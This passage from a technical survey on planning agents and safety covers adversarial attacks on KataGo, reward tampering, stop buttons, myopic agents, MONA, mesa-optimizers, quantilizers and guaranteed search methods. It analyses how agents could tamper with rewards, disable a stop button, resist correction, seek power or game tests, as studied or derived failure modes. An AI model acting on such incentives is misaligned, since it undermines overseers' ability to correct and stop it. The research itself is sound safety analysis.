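For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In each round, KataGo soon won over 95% of games against its training attacker at 256 simulations. The final attacker still won 42% of games at the search budget in the table. Another attacker, trained against none of the intermediate versions and with less than 5% of the defended program's training computation, won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore made attacks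 harder for some opponents, but it also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The starting network won 66% of games against the final version, a lead of about 115 Elo. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which limited the number of rounds.

The third defence tested whether the network's design was at fault. All the vulnerable programs were known or believed to use convolutional networks, which build up a view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a transformer instead, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, without further training, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 simulations, and a retrained attacker won 78% at 65,536. The transformer program had received only 563 GPU-days of training, against more than 20,000 for KataGo, so the attack took substantial compute relative to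 its target's training. Still, the result shows that a program can have the flaw without using convolution. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that only plays opponents with its own blind spots is unlikely to explore them. A separate team found that a network combining convolution with a transformer handled cyclic positions better than a similarly sized convolutional one, but not perfectly.

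Tseng and colleagues also tested whether slightly more search would prevent the remaining losses. They compared how quickly each defended program improved with extra simulations against the attackers and against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. Each program needed more search to reach a given win rate against the strongest attackers than against its copy, even though the attackers are far weaker at Go.

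### Average strength and worst-case strength

Elo ratings predict results between players who have never met by assuming that skill lies on a single scale. The cyclic attacker breaks this assumption. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. GnuGo, a program ranked around 10 kyu, is better than the attacker, and ratings collected by Wang and colleagues put AlphaZero, at 800 simulations per move, about 2,100 Elo above GnuGo. They estimate that KataGo at 4,096 simulations is stronger still. A player rated 2,100 points lower should win about one game in 180,000, but the attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo.

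The rating is still a good guide to ordinary play, where large rings are very uncommon. Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the flaw before, although professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019. Random testing would have revealed it only by including many of these positions. But an opponent who finds one such type of position can steer towards it, so that an otherwise rare error happens in almost every game.

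These attacks required favourable conditions. The researchers could run a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and the main attacker played about a million training games. An agent with no adversary might never reach a comparable position. An agent that keeps learning after deployment might also learn to resist an attack after losing to it several times, although Tseng and colleagues did not test this.

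Unlike most practical planning problems, Go also has exactly known rules. KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack are entirely search errors, since an exact planner with the same rules would save the ring whenever that preserved the win. A robot planning with a learned model could also fail because its model is wrong, so we can't estimate the robot's failure rate from KataGo's results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues see reasons to expect the opposite: Go programs are far stronger than humans, train against an opponent from the start and face only a limited set of legal moves.

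*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that can test agents in other domains without training a new opponent each time. It searches for varied situations in which a trained agent does badly against other agents, and it needs neither the agent's gradients nor a particular network design. Like the attacks on KataGo, it can reveal failures but cannot prove that none remain.

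## Safety properties proved for exact planners, and how substitutes can void them

An exact planner would not lose to the cyclic attack, but KataGo, which uses an approximate search, did. Some proposals for safe agents have a similar weakness. Their safety proofs apply to the highest-scoring plan and assume that the agent will follow it, but any agent that engineers could build would need a search that takes less compute than exact planning and might not find that plan.

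Many of these proofs concern incentives. An agent has an incentive to cause an event if it can do so and the event raises the score it uses to choose plans. An agent with no incentive to press a switch might still press it by accident while pursuing something else. A planner that examines fewer plans but scores them correctly will have more of these accidents, but its plans still gain nothing from pressing the switch. A learned value function changes the scores, so it can create an incentive that the proof ruled out.

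### Scoring plans with the current reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that can interfere with the process that calculates their reward. Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. At each step the reward is

R = Θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_r × (rocks in the goal area).

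The designer sets Θ_d to 1 and Θ_r to −1, so the agent should collect diamonds and leave the rocks. But the grid has two switches, and each reverses the sign of one parameter when the agent stands on it. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive changes Θ_r to 1 and collects the rocks as well as the diamond. One diamond and two rocks then earn it 3 per step, while the diamond alone would have earned 1.

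The proposed remedy is to score simulated trajectories with the agent's current reward function. If Θₜ is the current parameters and Θₖ is the parameters at a later step *k*, the agent maximises Σ R(sₖ; Θₜ) instead of Σ R(sₖ; Θₖ). A diamond and two rocks therefore score 1 − 2 = −1 per step, regardless of how the switches are set by then. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code.

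The agent also has to predict its own later actions. A "considering" agent predicts that it will follow whatever reward function it has at that later time. An "ignoring" agent plans as if it will always follow its current reward function, even if something later changes that function.

Everitt and colleagues claim that the considering agent has an incentive to preserve its reward function, because a changed function would lead it to act against its present goal. This incentive protects the function from accidents and attackers, but also from the user. In one variant of the grid, an expert who gives correct feedback and a fool who approves of everything both chase the agent to change its reward function. The considering agent runs from both, but if the fool catches it, it then runs only from the expert.

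The ignoring agent has no incentive to change or preserve its reward function, so it doesn't resist correction. For the same reason, it will walk across a switch that changes the function if that is the shortest way. It may also start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop, even if it can predict that the user will want only a million diamonds.

The claim about the ignoring agent depends on three assumptions. The agent must be able to apply its current reward function to any simulated state. That function must depend only on the state of the world, not on later reward functions. A change to the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's own actions. This last assumption would be false if, for example, other agents could read the agent's code and respond to it.

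### How a learned leaf value breaks the claim

The pseudo-code for the ignoring agent simulates every possible policy, scores each result with the current reward function and returns the first action of the best policy. The version for the considering agent works backwards from the last step through every combination of state and reward function. Both searches are exhaustive, and even a grid of 20 cells with four moves has 4²⁰, or about a trillion, policies that depend only on the agent's position. Everitt and colleagues do not discuss replacing the enumeration with tree search.

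The claim about incentives would still hold if the planner sampled fewer policies, because the current function scores each sampled policy and flipping a switch adds nothing to that score. The claim does require the current function to supply the whole score. A leaf value learned from past rewards violates this requirement in two ways.

A learned value network can be out of date. Suppose the agent has been collecting rocks, and the user changes the reward parameter Θ_r from 1 to −1 to stop it. With a discount of 0.99 and a horizon of three steps, the rewards inside the search carry only 3% of the weight of all future rewards, and the network's leaf value accounts for the other 97%. If the network learned from the old rewards, the agent will keep collecting rocks until retraining corrects the leaf values.

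The leaf value can also include rewards from earlier tampering. Suppose a diamond is already in the goal area, so doing nothing earns 1 per step, or 100 in total. The agent once crossed the rock switch by accident, received high rewards for rocks, and learned that states with the switch flipped are worth 200. A plan that reaches the switch in three steps now scores 3 + 0.97 × 200 = 197, compared with 100 for staying put. The planner therefore has an incentive to tamper, even though it uses the current reward function at every simulated step.

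Both failures are derived from the formula and have not been observed in a planner of this kind. Everitt and colleagues warn of a similar problem in an agent that plans with a learned model of its rewards. Once the agent has walked over the switches a few times, a good model will predict high reward for tampering. A partial remedy is to rescore all stored trajectories with the current function and retrain the value network on the results, but the network remains out of date during retraining.

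The learning rule can also turn an ignoring agent into a considering one. SARSA and Q-learning are two standard ways to learn action values. After an action *a* in state *s*, with reward *r* and next state *s′*, they move the estimate Q(s, a) towards these targets:

SARSA: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent really takes next

Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

If the user changes the reward function between the two steps, the next action a′ follows the new function. SARSA's estimates therefore include the effect of the change on later behaviour, and can fall for states in which users tend to make corrections. Everitt and colleagues remark that methods like SARSA, which evaluate the agent's actual behaviour, may naturally produce considering agents, while methods like Q-learning may naturally produce ignoring ones. AlphaZero's value network resembles SARSA in that it learns from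 the results of games actually played. Adding such a network to an ignoring planner could therefore give the planner an incentive to avoid correction. This division is only a rough guide, because one way of extending SARSA to agents whose actions others modify behaves like Q-learning in the long run.

### Tampering in trained agents

Off-policy learning, as in Q-learning, does not protect against tampering if the agent can influence the process that produces its rewards. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) trained DDQN, a descendant of Q-learning, on four small grids and TD3 on three simulated robots. Each task let the agent earn reward without doing the intended job. In their version of rocks and diamonds, for example, a switch raises the observed reward for rocks from −1 to 10. The plain learners exploited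 the flaw in all seven tasks, so tampering has been observed even in ordinary reward maximisers that do no planning.

Their own method applies current-reward planning to agents with learned values. When the agent has a new experience, the program trains two copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It then simulates both policies and scores each with the agent's current reward model for *n* steps plus its current value function for everything afterwards. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the program discards the experience.

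In all seven tasks, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The score uses a learned leaf value, so such values can support current-reward planning in practice. But the value function started from data without any tampering, which Opryshko and colleagues collected, for the grids, in copies of the tasks with the flaw removed.

Their guarantee depends on the accuracy of the scores. Let J be the true expected return and Ĵ the estimate, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If the program accepts an experience, then

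J(with) ≥ Ĵ(with) − ε ≥ Ĵ(without) − ε ≥ J(without) − 2ε.

An accepted experience can make the policy worse by at most 2ε, compared with training without it. This bound applies to each experience separately, and an agent accepts many thousands. ε is also not guaranteed to be small in general. To save time, the program checks only experiences whose reward differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, so once the model has learned to predict the reward from tampering, further tampering may go unchecked.

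A different failure occurs in a fourth grid, where the agent should water tomatoes but a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. Everitt and colleagues claim that an agent has no incentive to falsify its observations if its reward depends on its beliefs about the world rather than on what it sees. This requires a model that tracks the real state. Opryshko and colleagues' method prevented the exploit only when they gave it a transition model that the bucket could not distort. Learned models may lack this property. MuZero's hidden state has to predict rewards, values and policies, so if a real tomato and an illusory one earn the same observed reward, training doesn't force the model to tell them apart.

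The same dependence on an exact calculation appears in another of Everitt and colleagues' designs, in which the agent treats the user's reward function as an unknown fact and infers it from feedback. A Bayesian agent cannot plan to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction, because its expected belief after seeing the evidence equals its belief now:

E[ P(θ | data) ] = P(θ).

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the user wants rocks. It knows that the fool always says yes, so asking the fool leaves the probability at 50%. If an approximate inference network instead raises the probability to 70% whenever the fool says yes, the agent can raise its expected reward by asking the fool. Everitt and colleagues note that the guarantee already fails if the designer misjudges how reliable each source is. An inference network can introduce the same error even when the designer has judged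 correctly.

### Planning in a world without a stop button

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, changes the world model instead of the reward. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means hypothetical systems that match or exceed humans at solving problems in general. The agent learns about the real world, but its designer builds a deliberately different "planning world" for it to plan in. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility there,

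π* = arg max U(π),

and then performs the same actions in the real world. Holtman uses this approach to design an emergency stop button, a short-horizon agent and an interlock that stops the agent before it can rapidly improve itself.

In the stop-button example, the planning world does not include the button. Suppose 100 steps remain, each step of work earns 1, and disabling the button takes two steps. In the planning world, an agent that only works earns 100 and one that disables the button first earns 98, so the exact planner does not disable it. In the real world, suppose there is a 1% chance at each step that someone presses the button.

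A planner that computes an approximate policy from the planning world alone still has no incentive to disable the button, because doing so only wastes time. But a value network trained on real experience has learned from episodes that ended when someone pressed the button. With 98 steps left, it assigns a value of about 62 to a state with a working button and, if its data include periods when the button was broken, 98 to a state with a disabled button. A planner that uses this network and looks two steps ahead gets 2 + 62 = 64 for working and 0 + 98 = 98 for disabling the button, so it disables the button.

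A policy network trained in the real world is less harmful because it only directs the search, but the search may take a long time to override it. Suppose the network gives disabling the button a prior of 0.99, and the search correctly values disabling it at 0.98 and working at 1.00, after dividing returns by 100. Under Grill and colleagues' formula for AlphaZero's visit shares, with c = 1.25, disabling the button still gets about 98% of visits after 800 simulations. Working gets the majority only after about 15,000 simulations.

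Holtman's short-horizon agent plans over only a limited number of steps, so it has no reason to invest in anything that yields reward after them. Suppose the horizon is ten steps, and buying extra computing hardware reduces reward by 5 now but adds 2 per step from the end of the horizon onwards. The exact planner counts only the loss of 5. Engineers routinely improve a short search by adding an ordinary value function at the end, but here that would remove the safety property. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value function would add 0.904 × 200 = 181 to the estimated value of the purchase, so the planner would favor it. A search that stops after three of the ten steps can use a leaf value safely only if that value covers just the remaining seven, which requires separate training for each number of steps left.

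A utility-based interlock stops the agent when the maximum utility it could achieve in the planning world exceeds a limit. An exact planner calculates this maximum. A weaker planner finds only the best plan among those it has searched, which may be worth much less. If the limit is 500 and the best possible plan is worth 1,000, an agent whose planner finds nothing worth more than 400 keeps running.

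The agent cannot follow a plan it has not found, so the missed plan is not dangerous in itself. But an agent that replans at every step may find a series of improvements, each with a forecast just below the limit, and acquire a great deal of power before any forecast exceeds the limit. Overestimated leaf values instead stop the agent too early.

The failures of the short horizon and the interlock, like the stop button example, are derived from the design rather than observed in experiments.

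### Agents that care only about the present episode

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) remove an agent's incentive to seek power by having it maximise only the rewards of the current episode. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator who gives it rewards, and opening the door ends the episode. Influence over the outside world is useless to the agent because any benefit would arrive after the episode had ended.

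The proof shows that, under its assumptions, the agent eventually stops having an incentive to gain power outside the room. It assumes that the room works as described. A world model could predict rewards correctly so far while implying that they depend on events outside the room. To avoid such models, the agent favours those that use little memory, and the proof assumes that tracking the outside world takes more. The planner must also choose the policy with the highest expected reward up to the end of the episode, ignoring any reward after it.

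An ordinary value function can break this last step. Many reinforcement learning programs treat a time limit as an interruption and add the estimated value of the last state, as if the task continued. This is sensible for a robot that could have kept walking. In the sealed room, it would count rewards from later episodes toward the current one. If persuading the operator to be more generous next time lowers the current reward by 1 but raises the value of the final state by 5, the agent has an incentive to persuade the operator. The correct value at the end of an episode is zero. This failure, too, is derived rather than observed.

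*MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, applies a related idea to training. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. MONA gives credit only for the immediate reward and the approval of an overseer, who judges whether the action looks useful for the future without using its later results.

In one test case, a language model first writes tests for a piece of code and then writes the code. If the final reward depends on passing the tests, ordinary training can reward the model for writing tests that are too easy. Under MONA, the reward for the tests depends only on the overseer's judgment of them, so the model gets no extra reward for easy tests when the code later passes them. *MONA* found that this can prevent such two-step exploits.

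Unlike Cohen and colleagues' result, this property doesn't require an exact planner, since it concerns what training rewards. But it does require an overseer whose approval does not simply predict the final reward. Replace the overseer with a network V trained on later outcomes, and the signal for an action becomes

r + γV(s′),

which is the one-step target of ordinary reinforcement learning. The easy tests would earn credit again. Adding a search at decision time could have the same effect, because the search would look ahead to the final reward even if the policy had learned not to. Both points follow from the equations, and the experiments did not test them.

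MONA has limits even when none of its parts are replaced. An agent can still exploit a flaw within a single step, and it may pursue a longer exploit for reasons that did not come from this training. MONA also misses effective strategies that the overseer cannot understand.

### A heuristic with an objective of its own

The learned parts discussed so far were wrong because they learned from the wrong rewards or the wrong environment. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) raises the further possibility that a trained network, which it calls a mesa-optimizer, may itself carry out some form of search for an objective that differs from the one used in training. The two objectives may agree on the training data but differ on other inputs. In the worst case, the network performs well in training because that serves its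 own objective later.

Outer alignment is the problem of giving a system the right training objective, and inner alignment is the problem of making the learned system pursue it. Everitt and colleagues say that their results concern only outer alignment. Their exact planner has no learned heuristic that could be misaligned, but a practical version would.

A policy network that pursued an objective other than the planner's could hide plans from the search. In the two-route example, lowering Route B's prior from 0.01 to 0.001 would delay AlphaZero's first try of that route from about the 2,500th simulation to beyond the 230,000th. A value network would have more influence, since it supplies most of the score in a short search. Taking the lowest of several networks' value estimates would not help if the networks were trained in the same way, shared an objective and gave the same wrong answer.

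How much a heuristic can affect the result of a search depends on where the search uses it. If the heuristic only orders moves in alpha-beta search with no depth limit, its objective cannot change that result.

For a planner, the distinction between an internal objective and mere behaviour affects which errors to expect. A network with a blind spot errs in positions of a certain kind, as KataGo does with rings of stones, but a network that searched for ways to achieve a different objective could err in whatever way served that objective, including in situations nobody had tested. Critics who doubt that the distinction is important can point to a tree, which grows as if it were maximising the sunlight on its leaves. That description predicts its growth well whether or not anything inside the tree conducts a search. There is no sign that KataGo's network has a goal of its own, and for planning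 agents the concern about internal objectives remains theoretical.

### Whether weaker search is safer

An exact planner is certain to find any flaw in the reward within its horizon, while a planner that overlooks most plans will also overlook most exploits. This is a good argument that exact planning is the less safe case, contrary to what the discussion so far assumes. Holtman's own main concern is that a very powerful agent with an incompletely specified goal may achieve that goal perfectly and do great harm on the way.

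Suppose a planner samples *N* plans and takes the one with the highest reward. For most plans, the reward is the true value plus an error, where the value and the error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. But one plan in 10,000 is an exploit with a reward of 100 and a true value of −100.

| Plans sampled | Chance of choosing an exploit | Average true value |
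|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | −7.4 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −62 |

A little search helps, but beyond a certain point more search is harmful. MuZero and several Atari agents also did worse with a wider search, although their errors were in the planner's estimates rather than in the reward.

This protection weakens as the agent makes more decisions. With ten samples per decision, an agent examines 10,000 plans over a thousand decisions, so it has the same 63% chance of acting on at least one exploit. A search that samples again near its best candidates, as TD-MPC2's does, may find exploits sooner. If the agent also trains on its own results, a single success can teach it to repeat the exploit. Some exploits take hardly any search to find. Opryshko and colleagues had to collect their clean data in modified grids because undirected exploration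 quickly found the flaws in the originals.

No one controls how weak a weak search is, either. Faster hardware or a better policy network would strengthen the search and move the planner down the table, even if its reward stayed the same.

Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposes a way to limit the search on purpose. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over plans that the designer considers fairly safe, such as the plans a human might choose. It ranks the plans by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution. No plan can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so for any cost that is never negative,

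E[cost under the quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) × E[cost under the base distribution].

The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is. In the example above, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses an exploit 1% of the time and gets an average true value of about 0.87. Taking the best of 100 samples has the same 1% risk, and in general the best of *N* independent samples is at most *N* times as likely to be any given plan as a single sample is. Unlike the risk from best-of-*N* sampling, the quantilizer's risk stays at 1% however much computation it uses.

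The bound is only as good as the base distribution, and a network trained to imitate humans may produce plans that no human would. If useful plans are extremely rare in the base distribution, *q* has to be so small that the bound guarantees little. For a plan with a base probability of one in a billion to be chosen even a tenth of the time, 1/q would have to be at least 100 million.

Repeated choices also weaken the bound. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, each with a base probability of one in a thousand. The base policy causes it once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each action separately can make each one a hundred times as likely, and so cause it once in a thousand attempts. Choosing the whole sequence at once limits the increase to a factor of 100, but then the agent cannot respond to what happens along the way.

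Some alignment researchers object to any design in which one part proposes plans and another grades them. They argue that with so many possible plans, a single one that the grader wrongly rates highest is enough to make the search fail. Others reply that no known algorithm works as well as planning without its risks, and that developers will use planning if it works. They see the task as finding a reward that is safe to plan against, and think a deliberately weak planner at best gives researchers more time to find one.

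Weaker search can miss hazards as well as exploits. In the hazard variant of the two-route problem, the reward is correct, and searching less only makes the planner more likely to miss the possible loss. Whether less search makes an agent safer therefore depends on which is more likely to fail, its reward or its foresight, and designers often don't know.

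## Search methods that keep a guarantee

A planner can keep a provable guarantee without searching exhaustively if the guarantee depends on a part of the program that no network can override. Samples and learned estimates then determine where to search first, and errors in them waste time or reduce reward. Some methods limit how long the search takes or how far its answer can be from the best one. Others keep the agent within a cost limit or ensure that it can return to a safe state. All of these methods rely on a model of the world.

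### Limits on search effort

Levin tree search limits the work needed to find a solution. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, designed it for problems such as puzzles, in which a single agent must reach a goal and every action has a known, certain result. Each node *n* has a cost

d(n) / π(n),

where d(n) is the node's depth and π(n) is the probability that the policy would choose exactly the actions leading to it. The search always expands the node with the lowest cost and stops when that node is a goal.

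The number of expansions is at most *c*, the lowest cost of any goal. If a solution has ten steps and the policy gives the whole sequence a probability of 0.01, the search needs at most about 1,000 expansions. Every node expanded before the lowest-cost goal costs at most *c*. Since cost is depth divided by probability, each node's depth is at most *c* times its probability. The probabilities of the search tree's leaves add up to at most 1, so their depths add up to at most *c*. Every expanded node lies on the path to some leaf, so the search expands at most *c* nodes.

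Expanding the most probable node first can fail to find a goal. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 1/2 to entering an endless corridor with no side turnings. Every node in the corridor also has a probability of 1/2, so the search would never reach a goal elsewhere with a probability of 1/4. If the cost is depth divided by probability, it rises by 2 at each step along the corridor. A goal at depth two then has a cost of 8, so the search reaches it after about four steps along the corridor.

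Suppose the goal in the basic two-route problem is a return of 1, and the policy gives Route B a probability of 0.01 and each later choice 0.5. Going left and then right on Route B then has a probability of 0.0025, so Levin search's bound is 3/0.0025 = 1,200 expansions. If Route A has no further choices, the tree has only nine nodes, and Levin search expands each at most once. AlphaZero's search needs about 2,500 simulations just to try Route B, because it can keep returning to Route A. The comparison gives Levin search an advantage, because it is given the target return in advance.

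A policy that gives the solution a probability near zero makes the bound useless. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest averaging the policy with a uniform one. With equal weights, the new bound is at most twice the better of the two original bounds.

One test of Levin search used 1,000 levels of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The policy network solved about 65% of the levels from a single sampled sequence of moves, and Levin search with the same network solved all 1,000. LAMA, a strong planner without a learned policy, also solved them all and needed 3.2 million node expansions, compared with 6.6 million for Levin search. Two levels account for the difference, since on the other 998 Levin search needed 2.7 million expansions and LAMA 3.1 million. The network had learned only from levels it could already solve, which probably explains why it helped so little on the hardest ones. Mixing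 1% of a uniform policy into the network's policy reduced Levin search's total to 5.0 million.

Levin search must store every node it expands, and it is slow when many solutions exist but each is improbable. If half of the paths at depth *d* in a binary tree are solutions, it expands at least 2ᵈ nodes. LubyTS, a second algorithm in the same paper, samples whole paths of varying lengths and needs only on the order of *d* log *d* expansions on average. However, it solved at most about 90% of the Sokoban levels.

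The bound does not cover the quality of the solution. It counts expansions inside the model, so it still holds if the model is wrong and the solution fails in practice. For example, if a deterministic model of the hazard variant contains only the usual outcome, Levin search will efficiently find the dangerous continuation.

### Bounds on solution quality

To limit how much worse its choice can be than the best one, a search can keep a lower bound L(s) and an upper bound U(s) on the value of each state. It updates both with the expectimax formula:

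L(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) L(s′) ]

U(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) U(s′) ].

Each expansion can only narrow the gap between an action's upper and lower bounds. When time runs out, the planner takes the action with the highest lower bound. The loss from search error is at most the highest upper bound of any action minus that lower bound, a limit the planner can compute.

Suppose such a planner faces the hazard variant and knows that all returns lie between −999 and 1. It has examined every outcome except the 1% loss. The good continuation then has an upper bound of 1 and a lower bound of 0.99 − 9.99 = −9. Since the other continuations return 0, the value of Route B lies between 0 and 1. The planner assumes the worst about the unexamined outcome, so it takes Route A, which is worth exactly 0.6. This choice can lose at most 0.4 compared with Route B. A UCT search whose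 samples all missed the loss would value the good continuation at 1.

This requires the probability of each outcome, which a simulator alone doesn't provide. It also requires valid bounds at the leaves, and if these are loose, the search may examine nearly the whole tree. If the model omits the loss, the good continuation gets a lower bound of 1, and the planner calculates a search error of zero and takes Route B.

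In two-player games, a variant of MCTS called MCTS-Solver can also record proofs. It marks a finished game in the tree as a proven win or loss and passes this result upwards. A position is a proven win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a proven loss for the opponent, and a proven loss only if every move leads to a proven win for the opponent. A proven result replaces the average of the simulations, so earlier misleading simulations no longer affect the position's value. In the chess experiments with traps, UCT estimated one losing move at +0.004, which a completed proof would have changed to −1.

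Completing the proof can take a lot of computation, because the search has to refute every move the losing side could make. If an attacker can capture a ring of KataGo's stones in three moves, KataGo has two turns in between. With 200 legal moves at each turn, the search must check 40,000 lines to show that the capture is unavoidable. The game continues after the capture, so proving that KataGo loses would require searching to the end of the game. Where it has no proof, the program still relies on its value network.

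Learned heuristics are seldom admissible, as A* requires, because a network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average and so overestimates some states and underestimates others. If each state independently had a 50% chance of being overestimated, the chance of no overestimate along a 40-step solution would be about one in a trillion. Subtracting a safety margin from every estimate helps, but even if errors were normally distributed, a margin of five standard deviations would leave one state in 3.5 million overestimated. A margin that large also makes the heuristic much less useful, and errors in unfamiliar states may be larger than the normal distribution suggests.

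A program can instead use two heuristics. It calculates the total for each unfinished path with an admissible heuristic, then uses a learned one to choose which path to extend among those whose totals are within, say, 20% of the lowest. Any solution the program returns from this group has a cost of at most 1.2 times the best possible, however bad the learned heuristic is. The guarantee again applies to costs in the model, so the path can be useless if it includes a road that the map doesn't show as blocked.

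### Limits on expected cost and on any violation

Some agents must also respect a limit, for example on fuel or the number of collisions. The usual formulation gives each step a cost *C* as well as a reward, and asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

E[ C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … ] ≤ ĉ.

This limits the average cost but does not forbid violations. If the hazard variant counts the loss as a cost of 1 instead of including it in the reward, the good continuation has a reward of 1 and an expected cost of 0.01. With a limit ĉ of 0.01, the best policy always takes Route B and suffers the loss once in a hundred runs. With ĉ at 0.005, the best policy chooses each route with equal probability, for an average reward of 0.8. A ban on any violation would exclude the good continuation however rare the loss, and the agent would take Route A.

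The two requirements are equivalent when ĉ is zero, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it never occurs. But a planner that estimates the cost from samples can still wrongly estimate it as zero if none of the samples includes the loss.

A planner can enforce an average limit by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward. Route B then scores higher when 1 − 0.01λ exceeds 0.6, so λ must be below 40. CC-MCP (2018) adjusts λ after every simulation according to the estimated cost at the root. In *C-MCTS* (2023), Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues criticise CC-MCP for needing many simulations, acting too cautiously and taking its cost estimates from the planner's own model, which may be rough.

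C-MCTS estimates costs in advance:

1. In an accurate simulator, it runs MCTS with different values of λ until the average cost is just below the limit, and records the trajectories.
2. It trains several networks on this data to predict the future cost of each action. Together they form the safety critic.
3. When the agent plans, it adds the cost already incurred on a path to the critic's average prediction for the next action. If the total exceeds the limit, it leaves that branch out of the tree.

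If the networks disagree too much, the program ignores their prediction and keeps the branch. Unfamiliar actions therefore stay in the search, whereas taking the lowest of several value estimates would penalize them. In one test, a strict threshold for disagreement made the program ignore most predictions, and the agent exceeded its cost limit. With a looser threshold, the agent stayed within the limit.

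Parthasarathy and colleagues tested C-MCTS with an inaccurate planning model. On an 8 × 8 grid, wind in the top row pushes the agent down with a probability of 0.3, sometimes into forbidden squares. The planner's model has no wind, while the simulator used to train the critic has wind with a probability of 0.25. C-MCTS had no violations in 100 episodes, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. CC-MCP, which had only the windless model, had violations in 11% of episodes, although it used about 2,000 times as many simulations per decision.

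The critic can be wrong too. In another task, a rover looks for valuable rocks with a limited number of sensor readings. The more the training simulator overestimated the sensor's accuracy, the less safe the agent became. The argument that C-MCTS meets the cost limit assumes that MCTS finds the best policy for each λ and that the critic predicts costs accurately enough. Neither is certain with finite search and data, so the evidence for the method's safety comes mainly from tests.

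Using worst-case estimates allows a stricter limit on energy or time. In *Shackling Uncertainty using Mixed Criticality in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Cordeiro, Tardieu and Pautet (2024) plan for robots whose actions may use more of either than expected. Each action has an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of its worst-case energy or time use, and the designer marks some actions as critical. If the robot exceeds its optimistic budget, it finishes the current action and drops the remaining non-critical ones.

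For example, suppose a drone with 100 units of energy must collect data from a sensor and, if energy allows, take photographs on the way. A photograph takes 10 units, or 20 in bad conditions. Collecting the data takes 30, or 60 in bad conditions. An optimistic planner schedules seven photographs, so the drone may run out of energy before it reaches the sensor. A pessimistic planner schedules two. The method of Cordeiro and colleagues allows three. In the worst case, the first two photographs take 10 units each, the third takes 20 and reveals the bad conditions, and 60 units remain for the sensor.

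In simulated data-collection missions, this planner outperformed ordinary MCTS with either set of estimates. Its energy limit holds for every outcome within the pessimistic estimates, while a limit on average energy use would allow the drone to run out occasionally. If strong wind raises the energy needed for a photograph to 30, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Keeping a way back to safety

Some mistakes are irreversible. For example, a car that drives towards a wall too fast may have no action left that prevents a crash. A planner with a short horizon can enter such a state because the crash lies beyond its last predicted step.

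Cserna, Doyle and colleagues (2018), in *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, address this problem for agents that must choose each action within a fixed time. The designer supplies a test that recognises certain safe states, such as standing still. Their planner, SafeRTS, looks for a path to one of these states before it commits to a move:

1. It searches towards the goal for ten node expansions.
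2. From the most promising node it has reached, it searches for a safe state, using an estimate of the distance to safety. For a car that can slow down by one unit per step, the estimate is its current speed.
3. If it finds a safe state, it records the path. Otherwise it doubles the number of expansions for the next attempt. It then goes back to searching towards the goal.
4. When time runs out, it moves towards the most promising node that has a known safe continuation. If there is none, it stays where it is.

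Cserna and colleagues prove that one version of SafeRTS always moves from one safe state to another and eventually reaches the goal. The proof assumes finitely many states, a safe start, a goal that is reachable from every safe state, and the option to wait in any safe state. The goal heuristic must also be consistent, a slightly stronger condition than admissibility.

Every planner needs assumptions of this kind. Suppose a one-way path divides into two corridors that look identical for longer than the agent has time to search. One leads to the goal and the other to a dead end. An opponent could have put the dead end in whichever corridor the planner's rule selects.

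In tests on a racetrack and on a grid full of moving obstacles, a standard real-time planner sometimes crashed even with 1,000 expansions per action. SafeRTS never failed when it committed to several actions at a time. The theorem does not fully explain this result, because SafeRTS chose among safe paths using a slightly different rule from the one in the proof, and some of the moving-obstacle problems began in unsafe states.

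A shield applies the same idea to an agent with a learned policy. In model predictive shielding, the designer writes a backup policy, such as braking to a halt. Before the agent acts, the program predicts the next state and simulates the backup policy from there. If the backup policy would bring the agent safely to rest, the state is recoverable and the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy acts instead. An agent that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in recoverable states.

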